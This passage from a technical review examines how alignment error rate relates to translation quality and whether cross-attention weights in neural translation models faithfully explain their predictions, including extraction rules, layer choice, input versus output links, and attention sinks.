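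Fishel's *Simpler Is Better* tested a variant of IBM Model 2 that uses relative word positions, which researchers had passed over because its AER was worse than that of the hidden Markov model. Fishel compared the two models on six language pairs, in both directions and with two kinds of translation system. The hidden Markov model usually led to better translations, but in many cases by only 0.5 to 0.6 BLEU, and in others the difference was not statistically significant. The gaps were larger for Estonian, Korean and Finnish into English. AER had therefore mostly ranked the two aligners correctly, but it was a poor guide to how much translation quality would differ between them.

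### When a worse alignment translates better

Vilar and colleagues went further and made alignments worse on purpose. In one example, the German *wie sieht es ... aus?* corresponds to the English *how about ...?*, and *aus* comes at the end of the sentence, after the day and the date. Both the annotators and GIZA++ linked *aus* to *about*. With this link, the system can't extract *wie sieht es* and *how about* as a pair without including everything in between, so it gets a long phrase that it will hardly ever use again.

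Vilar and colleagues deleted links that lay far from the neighbouring links in both languages. On their German-English reference, AER rose from 20.8% to 24.2% and the F-measure also got worse, yet BLEU rose from 24.6 to 24.8. That gain is very small, and three other measures of translation quality got slightly worse. Their second case is more convincing. The system in it translates through a sequence of units, each pairing one source word with a target phrase, so it works best when the links follow the order of the sentence. Vilar and colleagues reordered the German words and forced the links into this form. AER rose to 26.4%, but BLEU improved from 18.2 to 19.4. When they instead gave this system the alignment from the first case, which had a lower AER, BLEU dropped to 14.8.

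They don't conclude that AER is a bad measure of alignment quality, because in their view people who look at alignments do find the ones with lower AER better. They attribute the problem to a mismatch between the alignment and the translation model that uses it. A correct link can cause errors in a model that has no good way of handling it. They also doubt that the reweighted F-measure solves the problem, since no weighting of precision and recall accounts for the translation model.

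Ayan and Dorr (2006), in *Going Beyond AER*, showed that changing a single setting of the translation system can reverse which alignment gives better translations. They compared five alignments of the same Chinese-English and Arabic-English corpora. The most accurate, which a trained combination method produced, had an AER of 15.9% on Chinese and left many words unlinked. A standard heuristic combination had an AER of 29.7% and linked far more words. The usual extraction rule lets a phrase include unlinked words at its edges, and under this rule the more accurate alignment gave the better system, with 26.1 BLEU against 24.5. Ayan and Dorr then kept the same links, and therefore the same AER, but required the first and last word of every phrase to have a link within the phrase pair. Under this stricter rule the more accurate alignment gave the worse system, with 22.7 BLEU against 23.2. On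 Arabic it went from 0.9 points ahead to 3.6 points behind.

Ayan and Dorr also designed an error rate that compares phrases instead of links. It is 1 minus the balanced F-measure between the set of phrase pairs that the aligner's links allow and the set that the human links allow. In one of their small examples, a missing link gives an AER of 0.20 and a wrong link 0.14, so the missing link is worse by AER. The phrase error rates are 0.33 for the missing link and about 0.5 for the wrong one, because the wrong link blocks most of the correct phrases. When phrases could have up to three words, the phrase error rate ranked the five Chinese alignments in the same order as BLEU. It didn't quite do so for Arabic, and it gave the wrong order for both languages under the stricter extraction rule. They came to doubt that anyone would find a direct correlation between an alignment score and BLEU.

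Ayan and Dorr found that precise alignments with few links lead to better translations, whereas Fraser and Marcu found that recall matters more. Corpus size may explain the difference, since Ayan and Dorr worked mostly with about 107,000 Chinese-English and 44,000 Arabic-English sentence pairs. Lambert, Petitrenaud and colleagues (2010), in *Statistical Analysis of Alignment Characteristics for Phrase-based Machine Translation*, examined ten alignments of a Spanish-English corpus at three sizes, from 0.55 to 34.6 million words. On the largest, BLEU rose with recall and with the number of links, and fell as precision rose. These relations weakened at the smaller sizes, and some reversed on a small Chinese-English corpus of travel phrases. But most of the correlations were statistically significant only for the largest corpus, and no alignment characteristic was significant everywhere. Size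 also doesn't explain every case, because recall still mattered more on Fraser and Marcu's Romanian corpus, which had under a million English words.

### Scores that work for a particular task

In *Better Alignments = Better Translations?*, Ganchev, Graça and Taskar (2008) addressed the complaint that nobody had turned a much lower AER into a much higher BLEU. They trained the two directions of a hidden Markov model together and encouraged them to agree on every link. Otherwise, a rare word can attract links from half the sentence, a mistake the two directions seldom make in the same place. On the Hansards, this cut AER from 15.4% to 7.0% in the English-French direction. They also computed the probability of each link over all alignments and kept every link above a threshold, whereas the usual method takes the single most probable alignment. BLEU improved by at least a quarter of a point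 in 10 of 12 cases, and by more than a point in 4.

So AER and translation quality can improve together. But this doesn't show that AER was a good guide to the improvement, because Ganchev and colleagues changed both the training and the method of reading off links. They wanted to choose the threshold by its effect on BLEU, but this was impractical for so many language pairs. Where they also lacked human links, they chose a threshold that gave the same number of links as the usual method.

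In *Estimating Word Alignment Quality for SMT Reordering Tasks*, Stymne, Tiedemann and Nivre (2014) give the clearest evidence that the right score depends on the task. They used five models and five ways of combining directions to make 25 alignments of the same two million German-English sentence pairs, then used the alignments for three tasks. The first was ordinary phrase-based translation. The second was learning rules that put German words into English order before translation. The third was reordering the training text itself so that it would be easier for a second aligner to align. Each figure below is a correlation coefficient (r, not r²) with the BLEU score of the resulting system.

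| Use of the alignment | Correlation of precision with BLEU | Correlation of recall with BLEU | Best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting phrases for translation | −0.25 | 0.56 | 0.3 |
| Learning reordering rules | 0.74 | −0.27 | 0.6 |
| Reordering the text before a second alignment | 0.83 | −0.58 | 0.8 |

Keeping only the links found in both directions gave the worst translation systems but some of the best reordering rules. Stymne and colleagues find this reasonable, because a program that learns rules from examples can miss many cases of reordering and still do well, as long as the ones it sees are genuine. They chose each $\alpha$ on the same alignments they used to evaluate it, as Fraser and Marcu did, so the exact values are not very reliable. The opposite signs for precision and recall don't depend on that choice. Reordering the text before a second alignment lowered BLEU whichever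 alignment they used, so the best alignment there was only the least harmful. With a smaller corpus of 170,000 sentence pairs, weighting precision and recall equally worked best for translation, while precision still mattered more for both kinds of reordering.

*Predicting alignment performance*, by Ahrenberg, considers a use of alignment unrelated to building a system, which is looking up how translators handled a phrase. Wrong links waste the reader's time, so one shouldn't give up precision for recall. Ahrenberg considers AER too coarse for this purpose because it doesn't reveal qualitative differences. He generated 50,000 artificial sentence pairs from a grammar that also supplied the true links and ran GIZA++ on them. Of the three models he tried, IBM Model 4 had the best precision and recall, but 89% of its translation units paired one word with one word, when the true figure was 81%.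 The far less accurate Model 1 had 78%, so it would have given a better estimate of how often translators depart from word-for-word translation.

### What a score for explanations would have to pass

Vilar and colleagues' defence of AER seems right within limits. AER is a reasonable measure of how closely a set of links resembles human links, at least when most of the reference links are sure. But it failed as a predictor of translation quality, and it took a separate experiment to show this. Faithfulness also differs from resemblance to human links, so anyone who uses AER to judge the faithfulness of attention weights needs to test the score for that purpose. One could keep the model fixed, vary the explanations, and check whether the score rises and falls with an independent measure of the model's reliance on each word, such as how much its output changes when that word is altered.

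Davis and colleagues found that all the metrics predicted BLEU well when they used only one way of combining directions, with $r^2$ between about 0.80 and 0.95. The metrics differed more in how well they predicted BLEU when the comparison mixed alignments of different kinds. People who evaluate explanations mostly want to compare different kinds, such as a method that spreads its weight over many words and one that picks out a few. So a test in which the score falls as more noise is added to a single method would not show that the score can rank two methods fairly.

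The relative weight of precision and recall should also depend on how the explanation will be used. Suppose a bank wants to ensure that its credit model never relies on an applicant's postcode. If an explanation leaves out the postcode when the model did use it, the bank misses the problem, while a few irrelevant words do little harm, so recall should count for more. Precision should count for more for a developer who plans to rewrite training examples around every highlighted word. A single ranking of explanation methods can't serve both users unless the same method wins under either weighting.

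For attention, how much Fraser and Marcu's objection matters depends on the test set. Most links in the German-English set are sure, so AER there is close to 1 minus the balanced F-measure. In the French-English Hansards, most links are optional, so an extraction rule that keeps only a few strong attention weights per sentence can reach a low AER while leaving most words unexplained.

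## How attention weights are turned into word links

AER compares two sets of links, so an extraction rule must first turn the attention weights into links. The usual rule averages the weights over heads, rejoins split words and links each target word to the source word with the largest weight. Researchers often combine the result with links from a second model that translates in the opposite direction. Every step discards information, and different choices can give error rates of 21% and 55% for the same model.

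### Layers and heads

In *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019) averaged the heads within each decoder layer of a German-English Transformer and scored the six layers separately. Layer 5 had an error rate of 32.6%, while layers 1 to 3 had error rates of 90% or more. Averaging all heads in all layers, a common baseline, gave an error rate of 55.8%.

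They found the best layer by comparing all of them on the test set, as Chen, Liu and colleagues point out in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (2020). This means they used the same human links to pick the layer and to score it. There were only six layers to choose from, and the same one was best for all three language pairs, so luck probably had little effect on the choice, but picking the best of 48 heads this way would be riskier. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by training one model in each direction and choosing the pair of layers whose links agree best with each other. This needs no human links, and on German-English it picked the layers that also had the lowest AER. However, it favors layers that resemble an alignment, and a layer can affect the output without resembling one.

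Averaging over heads hides any disagreement between them, but it can also bring out a pattern that no single head shows. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) compares cross-attention with saliency maps, made by blanking out parts of the audio and measuring how much the output probabilities change. In the top layer of a speech recognition model, single heads correlated with these maps at 0.32 to 0.52, and the average of the heads at 0.59. Averaging over all the layers as well gave almost the same correlation, 0.58. In the translation model of Garg and colleagues, however, averaging over all the layers raised the alignment error rate (AER) by 23 points.

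### Word pieces and the largest weight

Most Transformers read and write subwords, the pieces into which a preprocessing program splits rarer words. *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero, 2019) gives an example in which the German *herauspicken* ("pick out") becomes five pieces. Annotators link whole words, so researchers have to merge the pieces.

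*Attention is Not Only a Weight*, by Kobayashi and colleagues, first adds up the weights of a source word's pieces and averages over the target word's pieces, then links the target word to the source word with the largest resulting weight. Zenkel and colleagues and Garg and colleagues link the pieces first, then link two words if any of their pieces are linked. Suppose one source word has three pieces with a weight of 0.2 each, and another has a single piece with a weight of 0.4. The first method links the target word to the three-piece word, whose total is 0.6, while the second links it to the single-piece word. The second method can also give several links to a target word that has several pieces.

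When the largest weight falls on the token that marks the end of the source sentence, Kobayashi and colleagues leave the target word unlinked. They suspect that earlier studies removed this token, which would link the target word to the source token with the next largest weight.

Taking the largest weight discards the most information. Weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 give the same single link as weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. When a model puts weight on both *the* and *man* to produce *l'*, only one of them gets a link. A target word with two sure links always loses at least one, unless it is split into several pieces. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, by Ghader and Monz, adds a second measure that uses the whole distribution, the cross-entropy between the attention weights and the human links. This measure and AER both ranked the same one of two models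 as closer to the human links.

A threshold keeps every link above a certain weight, so a word can have several links or none. But weights sum to 1, so they tend to be smaller in longer sentences, and one threshold won't suit all sentences. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2020), in *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++*, fix the number of links instead. They multiply the weights from the two translation directions and keep the n highest products, where n is the number of tokens in the shorter sentence.

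### Combining two directions

Researchers more often extract links from each direction separately and then merge them. The usual method, grow-diagonal, starts with the links that both models produced and adds neighbouring links that only one of them produced. In a larger German-English model trained by Garg and colleagues, 32% of the links from one direction were acceptable, and the links covered 35% of the sure links. After merging, 94% of the links were acceptable, and they covered 30% of the sure links. AER fell from 66.8% to 54.8%.

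Merging the links from both translation directions makes sense for someone who wants good alignments, but the merged links don't work as an explanation because they describe neither model. If the German-English model puts its largest weight on *gekauft* when it produces *book*, and the English-German model shows no such link, merging may delete it. Deleting the link improves the alignment score but removes accurate information about the first model.

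### The word being predicted and the word just read

At each step the decoder reads the target word it has just produced, or that someone has supplied, and predicts the next one. Its weights at that step could belong with either word. For target word $i$, the two possible links are

$$\text{output link: } \arg\max_j \alpha_{i,j} \qquad\qquad \text{input link: } \arg\max_j \alpha_{i+1,j}$$

The output link uses the step that predicts word $i$, and the input link uses the following step, when the decoder reads it.

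A consistent shift in the links can raise AER sharply. Suppose a four-word sentence has a four-word translation, and each link lists the target word first. The sure links are (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4), and (3,4) and (4,3) are also possible. An aligner that proposes (1,1), (2,2), (3,4) and (4,4) has four acceptable links, three of them sure, so its AER is $1 - 7/8 = 0.125$. Another proposes (1,2), (2,3), (3,4) and (4,4). Only two of these are acceptable and one is sure, so its AER is $1 - 3/8 = 0.625$. However, each of its links points one source word too far along, until the sentence runs out. Moving every link back by one source word gives (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,3), which scores 0.125 again. The shifted output has five times the AER, although it is just as informative to anyone who knows about the shift.

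A decoder layer that follows the word just read produces a shift in the opposite direction. It attends to source word 1 while the decoder predicts target word 2, to source word 2 while the decoder predicts target word 3, and so on. Output links misplace nearly all of this attention, while input links recover all four sure links.

In trained Transformers, some layers give good input links but poor output links. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-English Transformer five times and took the best layer for each kind of link. Output links had an average alignment error rate (AER) of 47.7%, from layer 4 or 5, and input links had 29.8%, from layer 2. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern, with 33.3% for output links and 20.9% for input links. Their best input links came from layer 3, and layers 1 and 2 also did fairly well, at 31.5% and 22.7%. Garg and colleagues found error rates of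 90% or more when they read those layers as output links. In layers 5 and 6, input links had an AER above 80%.

Chen and colleagues also tested which word the decoder's internal vectors represent. They trained a small network to map each vector to a word embedding and checked which word of the sentence was nearest. This identified the word just read in over 98% of cases at every layer, and the next word in 83.5% at best.

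### Rival words

In *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Xu and Koehn object that the model computes attention weights before it chooses a word, so the weights are the same for every candidate. The objection applies to output links whatever their error rate. A translation of the earlier example, *Gestern hat sie das Buch gekauft*, could begin with *Yesterday*, which corresponds to *Gestern*, or with *She*, which corresponds to *sie*. If the largest weight is on *Gestern*, the rule links the first word to *Gestern* even when that word is *She*. Ding and colleagues conclude that a good interpretation method must be able to adapt to any output word we ask about, whether or not the model rates it the most probable.

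The argument is right that attention weights alone can't explain why the model chose one word over another, such as *Yesterday* over *She*. The weights may still correctly describe how the model mixed its source vectors at that step, since it used the same mixture to score both words. The preference arises later, when the rest of the network turns the mixture into probabilities. If both *Gestern* and *sie* had large weights, the full distribution would show that the model drew on both source words, but taking only the largest weight would hide this.

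The objection doesn't apply to input links, because the decoder has already read the chosen word when it computes the weights. The weights can therefore link *She* to *sie* and *Yesterday* to *Gestern*. But input links explain less for the same reason. When an input link joins *bought* to *gekauft*, the weights come from the step after *bought*, where they help to predict *the*, so they can't have caused the model to choose *bought*. A faithful explanation would include them among the influences on *the*, but an annotator would count a link between *the* and *gekauft* as an error.

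Kobayashi and colleagues' explanation for the better score supports this reading. The model may predict the wrong output word, but its input words are always right because the experimenter supplies them from the reference translation. A good input link therefore shows that the model can match a word it has been given to its source. Ferrando and Costa-jussà accept that input links score better, but say these links explain less about how the source influences the output, so they use output links to analyse their model.

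The speech models of Papi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Attention in the first two decoder layers correlated only 0.11 and 0.18 with the saliency maps for the word being predicted, compared with 0.58 and 0.59 in the last two. If translation models are similar, attention in the layers that supply the best input links poorly reflects what the next prediction relies on. The same test on a translation model would be more convincing, since speech recognition is a different task.

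### Forced and free decoding

Researchers can record the weights under forced decoding, while the model scores the reference translation, or under free decoding, while it produces its own. Ding and colleagues tried both and described the drawbacks of each. Forced decoding can make the model score words it considers unlikely. This aggravates the problem of rival words, because the weights may suit the word that the model wanted to write, while the human links concern the one in the reference. Zenkel and colleagues likewise call attention unreliable when the supplied word is unexpected. (The problem may be milder on the German-English test set than on new text. According to Garg and colleagues, its sentences come from the same parliamentary corpus that many of these models trained on, so a model may have seen the reference translations before.)

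Free decoding has no human links to compare with, so Ding and colleagues ran an automatic aligner on the models' translations in both directions. They counted the links found both times as sure and the rest as possible. For German-English attention, the error rate fell from 53.4% with forced decoding to 50.2% with free decoding in a Transformer, from 42.8% to 33.6% in a recurrent model, and from 38.5% to 27.4% in a convolutional one. Ding and colleagues suggest that models are more confident about their own words and translate more literally than people do. But the lower rates don't show that attention is a better explanation in free decoding, because the two references also differ. The automatic one accepts any link that the aligner found in either direction, and it includes the aligner's own mistakes.

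They also compared how widely the models spread their attention, and found that it was only slightly more spread out under forced decoding. From this they infer that forcing adds little noise. But the measure would not change if forcing moved the attention to a different word and left it equally concentrated. They say the best test would use word links annotated by humans for the model's own translations, which was too expensive for their study.

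### GIZA++ at 31% and at 21%

The setup affects the baselines too. On the same 508 German-English sentences, Ghader and Monz report an error rate of 31% for GIZA++, while Zenkel and colleagues report 21%. The better of Ghader and Monz's two attention models had an error rate of 37%, which is 6 points worse than the first GIZA++ figure and 16 points worse than the second. Later papers, including those by Ding and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, still repeat the finding that attention in recurrent models is comparable to GIZA++.

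The papers only partly explain the ten-point gap. Both groups ran GIZA++ in two directions but merged the links with different versions of the same heuristic. This difference is unlikely to matter much, because GIZA++ scored 21.0% and 23.1% in the single directions before merging, and two versions of the heuristic differed by 0.1 points on neural alignments in the 2020 paper by Zenkel and colleagues. Subwords don't explain the gap either. They improve GIZA++ from 21.4% to 18.9% in the tests of Garg and colleagues, but both of the conflicting figures appear to come from whole words.

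That leaves the training data as the most likely cause. Zenkel and colleagues trained GIZA++ on 1.9 million lowercased sentence pairs, including the test sentences. Ghader and Monz don't clearly state what they trained it on. Their translation models used 4.2 million pairs. If GIZA++ had the same data, an error rate of 31% would be surprising, since Garg and colleagues got 22.2% from whole words with 5.2 million pairs of similar text. A much smaller corpus could explain the result. Leaving out the test sentences might also have raised the error rate a little, as it did for fast_align in experiments by Ding and colleagues, from 28.4% to 30.8%.

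Ding and colleagues found that attention in their recurrent model was 21 points worse than GIZA++, while Ghader and Monz had found a difference of only 6. Ding and colleagues attribute this discrepancy largely to their own use of subwords. But nearly ten of the fifteen extra points come from their lower figure for GIZA++, which the preprocessing of their translation model can't have changed.

### One configuration, seven error rates

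Three of the papers used the same ready-made Transformer configuration, trained it on about 1.9 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament, and scored it by forced decoding on the 508 sentences. All figures below are for German-English attention in a single direction, averaged over heads.

| Source | Layers | Kind of link | AER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | last | output | 53.4% |
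| Kobayashi and colleagues | best (4 or 5) | output | 47.7% |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | best (2) | input | 29.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 | output | 33.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | average of all | output | 40.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | 3 | input | 20.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | average of all | input | 54.7% |

Input links match human links better than output links do when each kind uses its own best layer, but worse when both use the average of all layers. Someone who tested only one of these arrangements could draw the opposite conclusion from someone who tested only the other.

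Even the same nominal rule gave error rates of 47.7% in one paper and 33.3% in another, and neither paper explains the difference. The treatment of the end-of-sentence token may contribute, because Ferrando and Costa-jussà reduced the 47.7% to 39.3% by ignoring that token and the final punctuation mark. Chance differences between training runs probably explain little of it, since the five runs behind the 47.7% had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Such differences matter more for input links. When Kobayashi and colleagues used eight heads instead of four, the error rate of input links averaged 38.7% with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, so single runs could have led to very different conclusions. The error rate also depends on when training stops. Garg and colleagues report that a large English-German model had its lowest error rate, 42.7%, in the fifth epoch and 66.5% when training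 finished.

An alignment error rate (AER) depends on the model, the extraction rule and the setup, so a paper should report all three. Researchers should also fix them before looking at the human links. Otherwise they can try a dozen combinations and publish the best one, and readers can't tell how much of the score comes from trying so many. The right rule depends on the purpose. Someone who needs word alignments can reasonably use input links and merge two directions. For studying why a model produced a word, it makes more sense to use output links from that model alone, on its own translations, and accept a higher AER.

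## Where attention departs from human alignment, and why

The extraction rule accounts for some of the disagreement between attention and annotators' word links, but much remains under any rule. Researchers who examined where the attention went in these cases found regular patterns. In several of them, the attention seems to reflect the translation model correctly, even though no annotator would draw the same links.

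### Attention one word off

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles compared attention with links from fast_align in six translation directions. They used recurrent models that a group in Edinburgh had built for a 2016 translation competition, and ran fast_align on each source sentence and the model's own translation of it. Their match score is the share of output words whose largest attention weight is on the source word fast_align linked them to. Their probability mass score adds up all the attention weight on fast_align's links.

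| Other language | Match, into English | Match, from English | Probability mass, into English | Probability mass, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 14.9% | 77.2% | 16.0% | 63.2% |
| Czech | 78.0% | 76.1% | 63.3% | 59.7% |
| Russian | 72.5% | 73.4% | 65.0% | 64.1% |

In five translation directions, the largest attention weight agrees with fast_align for about three words in four. The scores exclude output words that fast_align left unlinked, which probably raises the scores, since attention has no obvious target for those words. But fast_align also makes mistakes, so a mismatch could come from an error in either attention or fast_align.

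The German-English result is too low for fast_align's mistakes to explain. In Koehn and Knowles's example sentence, all the attention appears to be one position away from the alignment links. Yet the system translates well. A German-English model from the same group scored 34.5 BLEU on news text, level with a phrase-based system. Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation, and they had seen equally large divergences with other training data.

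One possible explanation is that the encoder's vector at each position also carries information about the surrounding words. A decoder that uses the vector next to *Buch* may still get enough information to write *book*, and training doesn't reward it for using one position rather than the other. If this is what happened, the attention weights correctly show which vector the decoder used, and the mistake is to treat that vector as representing only the word at its position. Koehn and Knowles could have checked part of this by shifting every link one position and scoring again, which would show how much of the disagreement is a constant offset, but they don't report doing so.

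### Verbs and the words around them

In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz asked for which kinds of words attention and human alignment disagree. They trained two recurrent German-English models with different attention designs. In the "non-recurrent" design, the decoder computes its attention weights without access to the previous ones. In the "input-feeding" design, each step also receives a vector that includes the result of the previous attention step. Measured against human alignment links, the non-recurrent model had an AER of 0.60 and the input-feeding model 0.37. The input-feeding model also translated better, which might suggest that attention should follow word alignment as closely as possible.

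To look at individual words, Ghader and Monz used their cross-entropy measure, which they call attention loss. If annotators linked target word $i$ to $n_i$ source words, each of those words gets a share $g_{ij} = 1/n_i$, and every other source word gets 0. The loss is then

$$L_i = -\sum_j g_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij}$$

A word with one link has a loss of 0 if all its attention is on the linked word and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 if half of it is. The average was 0.46 for the non-recurrent model and 0.25 for the input-feeding one. (The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithm, so only comparisons between losses mean much.)

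In the input-feeding model, nouns had the lowest attention loss, and the loss for verbs was nearly twice as high. The loss formula may add a little to this gap, because a word with two links can't reach a loss of 0 even when its attention is split equally between them, and verbs average slightly more links than nouns (1.2 against 1.1). The attention weights show the difference more directly. Linked words received 68% of the attention when the model predicted a noun, 49% for a verb and 36% for a particle such as *off* or *up*.

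The model nevertheless gave the verbs in the reference translation a higher probability, on average, than the nouns. It tended to predict nouns poorly when their attention loss was high, but this relation was weak for verbs.

Much of the remaining attention for verbs went to words that plausibly matter. Adverbs, including negation, received 16% of it, and auxiliaries, subjects and objects received 9% each. Together these make up about a fifth of all the attention for verbs. The German sentence *Sie kauft das Buch nicht*, for example, means "She does not buy the book". After *She*, the model has to choose between *buys* and *does*, and the choice depends on *nicht* at the end of the German sentence. An annotator would probably link *does* to *kauft* or leave it unlinked, so attention on *nicht* would count against the model, even though a model that ignored *nicht* would mistranslate the sentence.

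Ghader and Monz conclude that verbs require attention to words other than the linked ones. Their comparison with nouns is weak evidence for this, because nouns may be harder to predict for unrelated reasons. Their word classes have no separate category for names, so the nouns presumably include them, and many names may fall outside the models' vocabulary of only 30,000 whole words. The weak correlation among verbs is better evidence, but it suggests only that attending to other words does little harm. To show that it helps, one would have to force attention onto the linked words and see whether the models predict verbs less well. Several groups had tried something close to this by training attention to match the output of statistical aligners. Ghader and Monz report mixed results, with large gains on e-commerce text full of product names and little or no gain on ordinary text. This fits their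 account, in which alignment is a good guide for nouns and a poor one for verbs.

Alignment error rate (AER) counts weight on *nicht* as a word alignment error, but it can't detect whether that weight is a fault in the model or in the explanation. It is a fault in the model only if it makes the translation worse, and a fault in the explanation only if *nicht* had no influence on the output.

### Weight on the end of the sentence

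Punctuation, rather than informative words, received 14% of the stray attention for verbs, 16% for nouns and 28% for conjunctions. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this pattern in a German-English Transformer, where it causes most of the disagreement with human links.

The errors in the output links from the model's best layer, layer 5, fall into five types. In three of them, the largest weight falls on the final punctuation mark or the end-of-sentence token. These three types differ in the target word, which is an ordinary word, a word without a direct translation, or the last piece of a word that preprocessing had split. Together they make up 60.6% of the errors for output links and 38.7% for input links, which concern the word just read. In the fourth type, a function word is linked to the next content word, and the fifth covers links to any other wrong word.

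Ferrando and Costa-jussà then measured the value vectors. The end-of-sentence token had a value vector of almost zero length in every head. The output of a head can't be longer than the weighted lengths of its value vectors:

$$\|z_i\| \le \sum_j \alpha_{ij} \|v_j\|$$

Suppose the end-of-sentence token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0, and no other value vector is longer than 5. The output is then at most 0.5 long, whichever words share the remaining weight. The residual connection adds this small vector to $s_i$, the decoder's own vector, and the layer passes on nearly what it received:

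$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(s_i + \mathrm{attn}_i) \approx \mathrm{LayerNorm}(s_i)$$

A large weight on this token therefore means that the layer took almost nothing from the source, even though on a heat map the model appears to have relied heavily on the end of the sentence. Which token plays this role seems to depend partly on chance. Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained the model with five random seeds, and in one run the final punctuation mark had the near-zero value vector instead.

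The words that attend to these tokens are often predictable from the target prefix. The clearest case is *gentlemen* after *ladies and*. In the same sentence, *by* depended mostly on *begin*, and *thanking* strongly influenced *for*. Across the test set, 49.1% of prepositions and similar words put more than half their attention on the final tokens, compared with 12.4% of verbs and 6.8% of numbers. Ferrando and Costa-jussà summarise this as a tendency of function words, but determiners (9.4%) and auxiliaries (4.5%) are function words too, and both rank well below nouns (24%).

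Ignoring the final tokens when extracting links cut AER from 47.7% to 39.3% for output links and from 29.8% to 23.5% for input links. Ferrando and Costa-jussà infer that the model still attends to relevant source words with its remaining weight. That is true for some words, but if the next-largest weight usually fell on the right word, removing the cause of 60.6% of the errors should have cut AER by far more than a fifth.

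Masking these tokens removes information that helps explain why the model wrote *gentlemen*. The unmasked weights show that layer 5 took little from the source at this step. The masked weights may recover the annotators' link to *Kollegen* without showing the influence of *ladies*.

### Does attention explain the prediction?

Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that cross-attention is well suited to interpreting translation models, and they claim in their title that the weights "largely explain model predictions". They offer several kinds of evidence, and some support these claims better than others.

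The near-zero value vectors are the best-supported part of the explanation, because the layer's small output follows arithmetically from the weights and the value vectors. But this applies to one layer at a time, and the decoder has six. The vector $s_i$ that enters layer 5 has already passed through cross-attention in four lower layers, so it contains information from the source as well as from the target prefix. Therefore, even if a layer adds nothing from the source, that doesn't prove that the prefix decides the word.

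Ferrando and Costa-jussà describe the link between the weights and the prediction as a whole as a correlation. Words that attend to the final tokens tend to be words to which the source contributes little. The same pattern could arise if the model had already determined words like *gentlemen* in its lower layers and where layer 5 attended no longer affected them.

The input perturbations add something that attention weights can't provide, because they change what the model receives and measure the effect on its output. For each source word, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added random noise to the embedding, the vector that represents the word at the input. The standard deviation of the noise was 1% of the embedding's length. They repeated this $N$ times and took the variance of the probability of the output word as the contribution of the source:

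$$C_S(y_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, \hat{x}^{\,n}) - \bar{P}\right)^2$$

Here $\hat{x}^{\,n}$ is the source with the $n$th sample of noise, $y_{<i}$ is the unaltered target prefix and $\bar{P}$ is the average probability over the samples. Adding noise to the prefix instead gives the prefix's contribution. These measurements cover all six layers at once, so they are much better evidence than the value vectors that the prediction of *gentlemen* depended mainly on the prefix.

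Noise this small, however, measures only how sensitive the model is near the original input, not what would happen if *Kollegen* were missing or replaced by another noun. The variance also depends on how certain the model is, because noise moves a probability close to 0 or 1 less than one close to 0.5. This is a problem when comparing the source contributions of two different words, but much less of one when comparing the source and the prefix for the same word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also show word-by-word contributions for only one sentence. Above all, the noise alters the source, not the attention on the final tokens, so it can't show that this attention is what stops the source from influencing the prediction.

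An ablation, which removes part of the model's computation and measures the effect, could test that directly. One could set the output of cross-attention in layer 5 to zero while the model predicts *gentlemen*. If the layer contributes almost nothing there, the probability of *gentlemen* should hardly change. The same operation should lower the probability of the first piece of the name *Burtone* much more, because that piece depends almost entirely on the source. One could also block attention to the final tokens, so that the softmax has to spread their weight over the other source words. If attention to the final tokens protects the prediction from the source, blocking it should make *gentlemen* more sensitive to noise in the source. Masking in the 2021 paper doesn't test this, because it changes only how the links are read off, not the model's computation. In his tutorial, Li calls it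 a conjecture that the model uses these tokens to skip attention, and that is a fair description for the translation model.

### Attention sinks

Researchers have since studied the same behaviour much more closely in language models, where a token that attracts a lot of attention despite having little meaning is called an attention sink. The sink is usually the first token, which is often a special marker for the beginning of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports that this marker receives almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B on a typical prompt.

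Barbero and colleagues also describe a head in Gemma 7B that shows this purpose clearly. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the beginning marker. Of the value vectors they plot, the marker's is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

Softmax weights always sum to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a consequence of this for an artificial task. Each sequence starts with a marker and contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the content so far, and at every other position it must output zero. The model can't give all ordinary tokens a zero value vector, because it needs their content at the trigger. It also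 can't give them much weight elsewhere, because their content would make the output nonzero. The marker can take that weight because it has no content that the model needs at the trigger. Any single-layer softmax model that solves the task almost perfectly must, with high probability, put nearly all its weight on the marker at every position except the trigger. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at one position. If the weights don't have to sum to 1, a single layer can solve the task with no weight on the marker.

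Results from trained models suggest the same cause. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a softmax variant that adds 1 to the denominator so that the attention weights can sum to less than 1. This variant reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

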